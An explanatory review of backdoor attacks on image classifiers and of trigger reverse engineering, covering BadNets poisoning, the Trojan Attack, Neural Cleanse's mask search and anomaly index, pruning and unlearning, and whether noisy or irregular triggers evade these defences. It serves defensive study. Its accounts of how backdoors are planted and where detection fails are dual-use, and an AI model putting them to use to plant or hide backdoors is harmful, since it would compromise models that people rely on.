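# Complex and random trigger patterns against trigger reverse engineering in backdoored neural networks

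## How a trigger is planted, recovered and removed

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Much of the research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, a type of road sign or a person's name. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one, but when a picture contains the trigger, it outputs the target label, which the attacker chose beforehand. The risk arises because training is expensive, so many users pay a third party to train their network, or download a trained one and adapt it, and cannot see what went into the training.

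Since 2019, defenders have been able to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. For each label, they use optimisation to find a small pattern that makes the model assign that label to clean pictures. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, they treat the model as suspect. The original tests of this method mostly used a very simple trigger, a white square in the corner of the picture. An attacker could instead use a square of randomly coloured pixels, an irregular blot or a faint texture over the whole picture, which raises the question of whether any of these would be harder to find or remove.

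### Poisoning the training data

The classic way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training set. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how well this works on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added one or a few bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and trained the network on the clean and doctored images together. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels. A doctored 7 differs from a clean 7 only by the mark in the corner, so the network can match both labels only if its output depends on that mark.

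An honestly trained network classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. The backdoored networks had error rates at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and some had lower ones, so a buyer who checks such a network on clean images will find nothing wrong with it. On digits with the mark, the backdoored networks output the false label at least 99.91% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then tested US road signs with three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs carried the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The more complicated pictures were no harder to plant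 than the plain square, at least in these three networks, so an attacker seems to lose little at this stage by choosing a complicated trigger.

In the last convolutional layer of the road-sign networks (the last layer that processes the image as a grid), Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons that were active only when the backdoor's trigger was present. Defenders later used neurons like these.

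The white corner square came from *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues that introduced the search by optimisation. They used the BadNets poisoning method on four classifiers, which recognised MNIST digits, German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), and faces from YouTube Face (1,283 people) and PubFig (65 people). For each classifier, they chose a target label at random and added a white square to the bottom right corner of the poisoned training images. The square covered roughly 1% of the image, measuring 4 by 4 pixels for digits and traffic signs, 5 by 5 for YouTube Face and 24 by 24 for the larger PubFig pictures. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label, was between 97.0% and 99.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

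### Searching for the smallest pattern

The defender in this setting holds the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power, but has neither the doctored training data nor the trigger. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoor is a short cut. In an honest classifier, a single change that turns every picture into a "stop sign" has to be large, because it must override whatever each picture actually shows. In a backdoored classifier the attacker has already arranged for a small change to do that job, for one label. Write δ(t) for the smallest change that sends pictures of every other class to the target label t, δ(i) for the same quantity at an uninfected label i, and |T| for the size of the trigger. The idea is then:

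δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every uninfected label i

δ(t) cannot exceed |T|, almost by definition, because the trigger is itself a change that sends pictures to the target label, so the smallest such change can be no bigger. This holds for a patch of coloured noise as well as for a white square. The claim that uninfected labels need changes far larger than |T| is an empirical assumption. It depends on attackers keeping their triggers small to avoid notice, and on uninfected labels being hard to reach. Even if both claims hold, an optimiser may get stuck on a change larger than the smallest one, and the case for random triggers rests on that possibility.

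To run the search, Wang and colleagues describe any candidate trigger by two grids of numbers. The mask m holds one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which fixes how strongly the trigger covers it. The pattern Δ holds a colour for each pixel. Together they turn a picture x into an altered picture x′, pixel by pixel:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The mask value m sets how much of the pattern's colour replaces the picture's at each pixel, from none at 0 to all at 1. The 4-by-4 white square can be written as a white pattern with a mask of sixteen 1s in the corner and 0s everywhere else. The search allows fractional values of m because an optimiser works by changing values in small steps.

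For a given label y, the search then looks for the m and Δ that make the following sum as small as possible over the clean pictures:

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f is the classifier, and the loss measures how far its output on the altered pictures is from y. The term |m| is the sum of all the values in the mask and measures the trigger's size. A fully replaced pixel counts as 1, and a pixel with a 20% tint counts as 0.2. The number λ sets the balance between making the pattern more reliable and making it smaller.

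This sum does not penalise a trigger for having complicated colours or a scattered shape. It puts no penalty on Δ, so sixteen pixels in sixteen colours are penalised the same as sixteen white ones. It also adds up the mask values regardless of their position, so scattered pixels are penalised no more than a compact square of the same area.

Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search because a value that is too low leaves the mask too large, and one that is too high stops the pattern from working. They aim to keep the pattern sending more than 99% of the clean pictures to the label under test. In *visualizer.py*, the program file that carries out the search (Wang, 2018), λ starts at zero, so the size of the mask carries no penalty at first. Once the pattern has reached 99% for ten steps in a row, the program switches the penalty on. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 whenever the pattern holds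 99% for ten more steps, and divides λ by about 1.84 whenever the pattern falls short for ten. The mask shrinks until the pattern begins to fail, grows back a little and shrinks again. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99% and can stop early after twenty steps without meaningful improvement.

Because of this rule, the search yields a working pattern for every label, infected or not, so a pattern's success rate does not show whether its label is infected. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports results for classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In four backdoored models, the pattern for the infected class worked 99.3% to 99.5% of the time, within one percentage point of the other classes, but its mask was smaller by more than 13,000 units in each model. A clean model showed a gap of about 7,500 on the same measure, so mask sizes evidently also differ between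 labels for reasons other than a backdoor.

The search has to run once for each label, so it is slow when there are many. On YouTube Face, it took Wang and colleagues 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total. They cut the total by about three quarters by stopping every search early, ranking the labels by their provisional mask sizes, and completing the search only for the hundred labels with the smallest masks and a random sample of the others.

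### The anomaly index

It remains to decide when one mask is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use a yardstick built on medians, which a single odd label can hardly distort. They take the sizes of the recovered masks for all labels and find the median. Then they take each label's distance from that median, and find the median of those distances. Multiplying this by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation, provided that the sizes follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of a label is its distance from the median size, in units of that typical spread:

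index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance)

If a label lies on the small side of the median and its index exceeds 2, they count it as infected.

The team's public code includes a backdoored classifier for the 43 German traffic signs. The 43 masks have a median size of 64.47 and a spread, including the constant, of 13.24. The mask for label 33 has a size of 16.12, equivalent to about sixteen fully replaced pixels in a picture of 1,024. It lies 64.47 − 16.12 = 48.35 below the median, and 48.35 divided by 13.24 is 3.65. The program flags only label 33. The cut-off is 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38, so the mask for label 33 would have had to be more than twice as large to avoid being flagged.

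The threshold of 2 is less reliable than it looks. Wang and colleagues give a score above 2 a probability of over 95% of being an outlier, but that figure assumes a normal distribution, while mask sizes cannot fall below zero and are spread unevenly around the median. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold sometimes produces very high false-alarm rates.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index is useless for models with only two labels. The median of two sizes is their midpoint, so both sizes lie equally far from it. Each distance therefore cancels with the median distance, and the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for every two-label model.

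Qiu and colleagues also planted simple triggers, a white square in one dataset and a white triangle in another, in four large networks of 19 to 152 layers. The triggers covered about 3.5% of the picture. The index distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight pairings of network and dataset. In five it missed the backdoor, and in two it flagged both models. As the networks got deeper, the recovered trigger looked less like the white patch and more like a picture of the target class. If the search fails on a noisy patch in a 100-layer network, it might also have failed on a white square there, so only a test of both triggers on the same network can show that the noise caused the failure.

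### What the search recovers from a white square

Wang and colleagues got better results on their own four models, most of which were much shallower. Every model with a white-square trigger had an index above 3, and every clean counterpart had an index below 2. On YouTube Face, however, the program flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one.

The recovered triggers sat in the same corner as the originals and worked slightly better, with success rates above 97.5%. Their masks were smaller, with sizes of 12.00 against the original 16 for digits, 14.71 against 16 for traffic signs, and 22.79 against 25 for YouTube Face. The difference was much larger for PubFig, at 171.11 against 576. In the colour models, many of the recovered pixels were not white, although the attacker's square was entirely white. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for these differences. The network may not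 have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different form may activate the backdoor more effectively. The size penalty also removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. Even for a very simple trigger, then, the search finds a pattern that activates the backdoor but may not match the one the attacker used.

The recovered trigger resembles the original more closely inside the network. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The attack still worked with all but the top 1% of these neurons silenced. In the traffic-sign model, the top 1% had an average activation of 42.86 on clean images, 270.11 on images with the recovered trigger and 304.05 on images with the original.

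### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

A defender who has recovered a trigger can respond in three ways. One is an input filter, which screens incoming images without changing the model. It measures the average activation of the backdoor neurons on each image and rejects the image if that average exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more triggered images but also rejects more clean ones. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the four white-square models.

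Neuron pruning changes the model itself. The defender sets the output of the backdoor neurons to zero, starting with the most suspicious, until the recovered trigger stops working. Although 1% of the neurons are enough for the backdoor to work, Wang and colleagues had to prune close to 30% of the layer in the traffic-sign model before the attack failed, because other neurons could replace the pruned ones. This lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. On YouTube Face, accuracy dropped from 97.55% to 81.4%, since the layer has just 160 neurons and many of them also contributed to normal classification. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better, reducing attack success to below 1% in all four models with accuracy losses under 0.8%. But a defender has to find the right layer by trial and error, and pruning works only to the extent that the recovered trigger activates the same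 neurons as the attacker's.

Unlearning, which means retraining the model on images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, worked best overall. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, and trained for a single pass. The original training had taught the model to associate the trigger with the target label, and the new examples undo that association. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger before and after retraining, and its last column shows a control retrained on clean images alone.

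| Model | Labels | Size of white square | Size of recovered mask | Attack success before | After unlearning with recovered trigger | After retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |

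The control column shows that retraining alone does almost nothing against these backdoors, so removing them depends on the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger works nearly as well as the real one. When Wang and colleagues retrained with the attacker's own white square instead, attack success ended between 0% and 1.41%. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on traffic signs.

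These results are for an easy attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, ran 11,492 pairings of attacks with defences and found that most defences remove BadNets easily, but most fail against a trigger blended faintly into the whole image. Trigger recovery has remained useful. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, sum up a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors and call trigger recovery "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitive rounds. They also report that mitigation can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that a treated model is clean.

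### Four kinds of complexity and three questions

Wang and colleagues themselves first questioned whether their search could handle complicated triggers. In models from a different attack, which used more intricate triggers, it had returned patterns that looked little like the originals. They reasoned that a more random pattern "might increase the difficulty of reverse engineering the trigger". If the optimiser fails to converge and returns a large mask, the infected label no longer stands out, the index drops below 2 and the defender accepts the model as clean.

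When Wang and colleagues tried squares of randomly coloured pixels, the index still flagged all four models. Random squares may be somewhat harder to recover than white ones, because the optimiser has to push each pixel towards a different colour instead of pushing them all towards white. But the search adjusts each pixel's colour separately for both kinds of square, and it does not have to match the attacker's colours, as the off-white pixels recovered from white squares show.

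"Complex" can refer to at least four properties of a trigger, which affect the search in different ways. Colour is part of the pattern Δ, which the search does not penalise, so a noisy square can protect an attacker only by making the optimisation harder. A jagged outline changes the mask's shape without making it larger, and the search has no built-in preference for tidy outlines, so it should be able to represent a jagged trigger as easily as a square one.

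Trigger size affects detection directly, because the index compares the sum of the mask across labels. A larger trigger can produce a larger recovered mask even if the optimiser works perfectly, and large enough squares do have an index below the threshold. An experiment that replaces a small white square with a large multi-coloured logo changes colour, shape and size at once, so a failure gives little evidence of which change was responsible.

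A trigger can also be different for each picture. The search fits a single m and a single Δ to all the clean pictures, so it cannot express a separate pattern for each one, whatever the value of λ. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that many classical tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers specific to one sample. A patch of random colours is still a reusable patch if it stays the same on every picture.

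A defense can be counted as successful if the index flags the model, if the recovered trigger resembles the attacker's, or if retraining on the recovered trigger (unlearning) disables the attacker's. A defense can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. On PubFig, the recovered mask was less than a third the size of the original square and resembled it poorly, yet the index flagged the model and unlearning reduced attack success from 97.03% to 6.09%.

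A backdoored model can be repaired even if detection fails to flag it. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels, the anomaly index became unreliable because small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered a close approximation of each trigger. In a model with all 43 labels infected, retraining on the recovered triggers cut average attack success to 2.83%.

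## Irregular triggers from the Trojan Attack

Two models made with the Trojan Attack, which plants a backdoor in a trained network without its training data, led to the suspicion that complicated triggers are hard to recover. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, fixed the trigger's shape and used an optimiser to adjust the colours inside it until a few chosen neurons responded strongly, so the colours may not form a recognisable pattern. They then retrained the later layers so that those neurons led to the target label. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, describe the resulting triggers as much more complicated than those of BadNets, with a colour pattern that is "usually irregular" even when the outline is a plain geometric shape.

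Liu and colleagues released some of their backdoored models, and Wang and colleagues ran their search on two of them. Both are versions of VGG-Face, a 16-layer network that recognises 2,622 people. One has a square trigger in the bottom right corner, with an attack success rate of 99.9%, and the other has a watermark of text and a symbol, with a rate of 97.6%. Each trigger covers about 7% of the picture.

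### A smaller pattern in the wrong place

The attacker's square replaced 3,481 pixels, but the recovered mask had a size of 311. For the watermark, the sizes were 3,598 and 574. Both recovered triggers looked different from the originals and were in a different part of the picture. Even so, the anomaly index was above 3 for both models and below 2 for the clean network they came from. The search also flagged one uninfected label in the square model and none in the watermark model.

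A second recovery method, *DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, also flagged both models. It trains one generator network to produce candidate triggers for every label, using pictures reconstructed from the model instead of real clean pictures. On its version of the anomaly index, which has the same cut-off of 2, the square model scored 6.91 and the watermark model 6.68. The paper's own white-square models scored only 3.59 for digits and 3.15 for traffic signs. The method may be less dependable than these scores suggest. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common conditions, reports average scores below 1 for DeepInspect against all eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

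The search found a working pattern about one eleventh the size of the square and another about one sixth the size of the watermark, so the attacker's triggers were far larger than the smallest that worked. This mismatch differs from the failure that Wang and colleagues feared, in which complicated triggers would produce unusually large masks.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the attack plants its backdoor. Retraining the network around a few chosen neurons also affects others, so a wider range of patterns activates the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest one it can find. Guo and colleagues give a similar account, in which the attack finds a pattern the network already responds to and then strengthens that response. On either account, the attacker's trigger is only one of several that work, so there is no particular reason to expect a defender to recover that one.

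Of the white-square models, PubFig is the closest comparison to the two Trojan Attack models, with the same 16-layer design and picture size. The table compares the three models, and all its figures come from Wang and colleagues.

| | PubFig, white square | Trojan Attack, square | Trojan Attack, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 65 | 2,622 | 2,622 |
| Size of original trigger | 576 | 3,481 | 3,598 |
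| Size of recovered mask | 171 | 311 | 574 |
| Backdoor neurons, mean activation on clean images | 5.38 | 2.14 | 1.20 |
| The same, with recovered trigger | 19.28 | 8.10 | 6.93 |
| The same, with original trigger | 25.88 | 17.11 | 13.97 |
| Overlap between the two triggers' top neurons | 0.775 | 0.104 | 0.117 |
| Attack success before treatment | 97.03% | 99.90% | 97.60% |
| After unlearning with recovered trigger | 6.09% | 3.70% | 0.00% |
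| After unlearning with original trigger | 1.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| After retraining on clean images only | 93.30% | 10.91% | 0.00% |

### Why the filter and pruning did worse

In the white-square models, the recovered trigger resembled the original more closely in the neuron activations it produced than in appearance, but this was much less true of the Trojan Attack models. In the Trojan Attack square model, the recovered trigger raised the average activation of the backdoor neurons from 2.14 to 8.10, less than half the 17.11 produced by the original. In PubFig, it reached about three quarters of the original's level.

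The overlap figures show a larger difference. For each trigger, Wang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. That layer has 4,096 neurons in this design, so each set holds about 41. An overlap of 0.104 means that the recovered and original squares share only about 8 of those neurons, compared with about 36 for PubFig.

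Both the input filter and pruning depend on this overlap. The filter checks only the recovered trigger's neurons, so it can miss a picture whose trigger works mainly through other neurons. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean pictures, it missed 4.3% of triggered pictures in one Trojan Attack model and 28.5% in the other, compared with less than 1.63% in every white-square model. When Wang and colleagues allowed fewer false alarms, the miss rates were much higher.

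Pruning failed, and a defender could easily overlook the failure. The defender silences neurons in an order based on the recovered trigger, so neurons that only the original trigger excites are late in the order and survive. After Wang and colleagues silenced 30% of the layer in the square model, the recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of pictures.

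In the traffic-sign model with a white square, the success rates of the recovered and original triggers fell together, so a defender could use the recovered trigger to judge when the original had stopped working. In the Trojan Attack model, the recovered trigger's success rate is badly misleading. A defender, who never sees the original trigger, would wrongly conclude from it that the backdoor was almost gone.

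### Backdoors that clean retraining removes

Unlearning with the recovered triggers looks like a clear success. It cut the original square's success rate to 3.70% and the watermark's to zero, and it raised accuracy on clean pictures from about 71% to about 79% in both models. The clean network's accuracy was 77.2% before the attack, so unlearning more than restored the accuracy lost to the attack.

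But when Wang and colleagues retrained on clean pictures alone as a control, the success rate fell to 10.91% for the Trojan square and to zero for the Trojan watermark. The same control had left all four white-square backdoors above 93%. A defender could therefore have removed most of either Trojan backdoor without recovering its trigger. Using the recovered trigger made no measurable difference for the watermark and lowered the square's success rate by about seven more percentage points.

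Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to the Trojan Attack concentrating on a few neurons. Clean training that resets some of them disables the backdoor, whereas BadNets spreads its changes over all the layers. *ConFoc* (2020), which proposes another way to repair backdoored models, similarly explains that the attack alters only the later layers, so there is less to undo. The PubFig result fits neither explanation well. Wang and colleagues trained only the last four of that model's sixteen layers when they planted the white square, yet clean retraining barely affected the backdoor.

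The amount of retraining may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues' single pass covered about 262,000 pictures for VGG-Face, a tenth of the training data, but only about 3,500 to 38,000 for the white-square models. The Trojan Attack models therefore had many more chances to lose their backdoors.

*ConFoc* supports this reading with a retest of the same two released models, restricted to 40 of the 2,622 people and retrained for several passes on 50 clean pictures of each. Attack success fell from 99.73% to 0.94% for the square and from 81.18% to 0.40% for the watermark. Several passes of clean retraining also removed a BadNets backdoor with a white-square trigger from a traffic-sign network, cutting attack success from 93.81% to zero. The network and training settings differed from those of Wang and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, BadNets backdoors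 evidently do not always survive clean retraining, and Wang and colleagues' figures above 93% may be high in large part because their retraining was brief.

The recovered watermark was more useful when clean pictures were scarce. With about 17 pictures per person, the watermark's success rate was 9.08% after several passes of clean retraining and 1.34% after a single pass of unlearning with the recovered trigger. The retest could not make the same comparison for the square, because the watermark was the only recovered trigger published by Wang and colleagues that "worked as expected" in *ConFoc*. *ConFoc* used the attacker's own square instead, so its low figures for unlearning the square are not evidence about the recovered one.

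Chen and colleagues also retrained both models with triggers from their generator. After ten passes, attack success was 9.7% for the square and 8.9% for the watermark. Their white-square models ended at 7.4% and 8.8%, so the irregular triggers were about as easy to remove as the plain ones. They report no control retrained on clean pictures alone, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the generated triggers.

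### Complexity, size and method of planting

Later papers have treated this case as evidence about trigger complexity. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) states that trigger recovery works for simple patterns but performs worse on "more complex triggers", and gives the Trojan Attack as an example. This matches the appearance of the recovered triggers and the filter and pruning results, but not the detection results, since detection succeeded on both models. It also does not match the unlearning results, since *CLEANN*'s comparison table lists attack success of 3.7% and 0% after the treatment by Wang and colleagues.

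Even where recovery did worse, complexity may not be the reason. The Trojan Attack triggers had irregular colours, but they also covered about seven times as large a share of the picture as the white squares. The attacker had tuned them to particular neurons and planted them by a different kind of retraining. The retraining alone could explain the mismatch, because Wang and colleagues attribute the wider range of working triggers to it. The number of labels also differed, and the index depends on how each mask compares with those of the other labels.

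The watermark also spreads across the whole face. In Liu and colleagues' own tests of different shapes, a watermark worked on 59.1% of pictures of people the network had been trained to recognise, while a square worked on 86.8%. They explain that some layers pass on only the strongest signal from each region of the picture, so a thinly spread trigger is less likely to get through. Wang and colleagues put the attack success of the released watermark model at 97.6%, but Javaheripi and colleagues measured 58.6%. If the lower figure is more accurate, the backdoor was weak from the start, and its complete removal by clean retraining is less surprising.

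*TrojanZoo* comes closer to a fair test because it uses triggers of 3 by 3 pixels for both BadNets and the Trojan Attack. It tests them on CIFAR-10 and averages over ten models for each attack. The search by Wang and colleagues gave an average anomaly index of 3.08 for BadNets and 2.69 for the Trojan Attack, a difference smaller than the variation between models. The recovered masks had sizes of 4.98 and 4.65 respectively, compared with 9 for the original triggers.

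At this size, the search also found the Trojan Attack triggers in the right place. On the benchmark's measure of overlap between the recovered and original masks, which runs from 0 to 1, the Trojan Attack scored 0.70 and BadNets 0.55. The order reversed under the modified search of Guo and colleagues, with 0.42 for the Trojan Attack and 0.70 for BadNets, so neither attack's triggers were consistently harder to locate. The Trojan Attack and its tuned colours therefore do not always cause recovery in the wrong place. Where it occurred, the large triggers or the face-recognition network may have contributed.

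The backdoors also differed less in how well they survived retraining. Using fainter versions of the triggers, *TrojanZoo* reports that retraining the whole network cut attack success from 72.4% to 30.4% for BadNets and from 91.5% to 27.1% for the Trojan Attack. The Trojan Attack lost more, but the difference was far smaller than the one between 93% and zero in the face models. The benchmark still changes the trigger's colours and the planting method together, so an opposite effect of the planting method could hide an effect of colour.

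## Squares of randomly coloured pixels

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of colour by changing only the trigger's colours and keeping its size, position and planting method the same. They used the digit, traffic sign and two face datasets on which they had tried white squares, and poisoned the training data as before, but with a noisy square, in which each pixel has a random colour. The digits are greyscale, so their noisy squares contain only random shades of grey.

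The anomaly index was above the detection threshold of 2 for all four models. Wang and colleagues give the values only in a bar chart whose axis ends at 5, so each lies between 2 and 5.

The input filter and unlearning also worked against noisy squares. With its threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 0.01% of triggered images in every model, compared with up to 1.63% for white squares. PubFig has only 650 test images, so the filter must have missed none of them. Unlearning brought attack success below 4.2% in all four models and lowered accuracy by at most 3.1%, compared with worst results of 6.70% and 3.6% for white squares. The noisy squares were therefore slightly worse for the attacker on every figure Wang and colleagues published, but the gaps are too small to show that noise is easier to remove.

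They also tried other trigger shapes on the traffic signs, including a triangle and a checkerboard, and report that all their detection and mitigation techniques "worked as expected", but they give no figures for these shapes. The checkerboard result is unsurprising because the size penalty does not favour solid patches over scattered pixels.

Yuanshun Yao, who co-wrote the paper, also reported these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020). The thesis repeats the wording and the numbers and adds no detail about the noisy squares.

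### Why random colours need not help the attacker

The size penalty in the search formula applies to the mask and not to the colours, which may explain these results. In a colour picture, a 4-by-4 trigger has a mask of size 16 and 48 colour values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and the search can set all 48 without penalty. The 24-by-24 square on PubFig has a mask of size 576 and 1,728 free colour values.

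Having more distinct colours to find does not add steps to the search in any obvious way. If x′ is again the altered picture, the effect of a small change in one colour value on the loss is:

∂loss/∂Δ = m · ∂loss/∂x′

At every step, the optimiser gives each of the 48 colour values its own correction, in proportion to how strongly the mask covers that pixel. The values can move in different directions. The corrections are largest where the mask is close to 1, which suits the search program because it starts to shrink the mask only after it has found a working pattern.

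The search also does not need to find the attacker's exact colours, as the off-white pixels recovered from white squares showed. *UNICORN* (2023), which proposes a more general method of trigger recovery, reports that in other models too, a trigger similar but not identical to the attacker's can activate the backdoor. In one of its examples, the attacker used a yellow patch in the upper right corner, and the recovered patch had the same colour and position. *CEPA* (2024), another recovery method, found a patch in the right place that looked different from the original.

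Detection also does not require an exact mask. In a model like the public traffic-sign one, the index would still flag the label if the search returned a mask twice the size of a 16-pixel noisy square.

All of this is inferred from the formula, and it shows only that a noisy square is penalised no more than a white one once the search has found it. The search might not find it, because an optimiser moves by small improvements. When the trigger is white, simply making the corner brighter produces something like it, so a rough first guess is likely to bring some improvement. The pixels of a noisy square average out to a middling grey, and a rough guess may bring little improvement until many of the pixels are about right.

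An opposing effect is that a search starting from random colours has less distance to cover when the trigger is noise than when it is white. On a scale from 0 to 1, a randomly chosen starting value is on average 1/2 away from white and 1/3 away from another random value. The formula does not determine which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between networks.

### How far the result reaches

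The four models show that a small, fixed square of noise can fail to protect a backdoor, but little beyond that. Each square kept the same colours on every picture, so a single recovered pattern can stand in for it. Wang and colleagues mention no change of size, so the squares presumably covered 1% to 2% of the picture, like the white ones.

The networks were also shallow by later standards, with between four and sixteen layers. The index often failed on the deeper networks of Qiu and colleagues even with plain white triggers, so it may not work on a network of 100 layers even though it succeeded with noise triggers in these four.

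The experiment also seems to have been small. Wang and colleagues call these "simple tests" and mention no repeated runs, whereas they averaged the index over ten rounds when they varied the size of white squares. They also leave out the control that retrains on clean images alone. White-square backdoors had survived that control, so the recovered trigger probably caused the unlearning here as well, but the test does not confirm it.

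A larger omission is that Wang and colleagues do not report how closely the recovered triggers resembled the noise, either in appearance or in the neurons they activated. The index could flag a model, and unlearning could repair it, even if the recovered colours looked nothing like the attacker's. The test therefore shows whether noise prevents detection and removal in these models, but not whether it makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, which was the original worry.

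Even the standard measure of closeness would only partly fill this gap. *TrojanZoo* computes its overlap score by dividing the number of pixels that both masks change by the number that either mask changes. A recovered mask with 12 pixels, all inside a 16-pixel original, scores 12/16, or 0.75. The score does not depend on the pattern Δ, so a recovered square in the right place with every colour wrong would score 1. Measuring how well noise is recovered would also require comparing the colours.

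### A larger test with mixed results

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), a paper on a different detector, came closest to a large re-run. It tested trigger recovery as one of its baselines, on 256 backdoored and 256 clean models for each dataset. Each backdoored model had its own trigger, a square of between 2 by 2 and 5 by 5 pixels with random pixel values and a random position. The target label was also random, and between 5% and 50% of the training data was poisoned.

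The paper reports results as AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The search by Wang and colleagues reached 92.43% on MNIST but only 53.71% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result supports the original finding on far more models. The CIFAR-10 result is close to guessing and is the best evidence that random colours might defeat the search.

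It is weak evidence for that conclusion, however, because the paper has no matching set of models with white squares. Without one, we cannot tell whether the search failed because of the noise or would have failed on these CIFAR-10 models anyway. The paper also reimplemented the search in another programming framework and assumed the defender had clean data equal to only 2% of the training set.

The classifiers' low accuracy may have been part of the problem. The clean CIFAR-10 models labelled only 61.34% of pictures correctly, compared with 92% to 95% for the clean CIFAR-10 networks in TrojanZoo. A small change might be enough to push a poor classifier from one label to another. The masks for uninfected labels would then be small too, and the infected label would no longer stand out. CIFAR-10 alone does not make the search fail, since the average index for small BadNets patches on that dataset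 in TrojanZoo was well above the threshold.

One result suggests that neither the classifiers nor the rewritten program explains everything. The paper also tested models backdoored by a latent attack, which plants a backdoor in a network that someone else later adapts to their own task. The search scored 83.79% on CIFAR-10 models of this kind with 5-by-5 triggers. But the latent attack changes how the backdoor is planted, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of noise either.

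The paper's own detector did much better on the noisy squares, with an AUC of 99.77% on MNIST and 91.95% on CIFAR-10. It uses a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs on a few chosen inputs, without searching for a trigger. The classifier is trained on thousands of small models of both kinds. Many of these had random squares of the same sizes as triggers, which gave the detector an advantage. But it also scored between 89.38% and 99.93% across the two datasets on shapes absent from that training, including an apple, a heart and a watermark filled with random pixel values. So the CIFAR-10 backdoors were still detectable despite the noise, even if trigger recovery missed them.

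No study published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have directly repeated the noisy-square test by comparing white and noisy squares in the same networks. This is a little surprising, since the experiment would need few resources.

### Colour and the strength of the backdoor

The trigger's colour also affects how well a network learns the backdoor. This effect is not visible in Wang and colleagues' results because, for their BadNets attacks, they adjusted the share of poisoned images to between 10% and 20% until the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data has less freedom to adjust that share.

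The most systematic study of the question is *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023). They trained thousands of backdoored classifiers, using four network designs and three datasets, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the images. Their square triggers were black, white or a randomly generated shade of green, and measured 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height. They started from pretrained networks and kept most of the layers fixed, which made backdoors harder to plant than in networks trained from scratch.

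The best colour depended on what surrounded the trigger. Black squares worked badly in the corners of MNIST images because those corners are already black, while white squares worked well. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs with 200 labels, triggers in the corners mostly had success rates around zero, but the largest green squares reached up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, one network design learned small white squares much more readily than small black ones. In one comparison, attack success was about 10% with a black square and almost 90% with a white one, although the white square was also in a different corner. Abad and colleagues conclude that colour can matter a lot, but its effect varies so much with the dataset and network that an attacker would struggle to optimise it.

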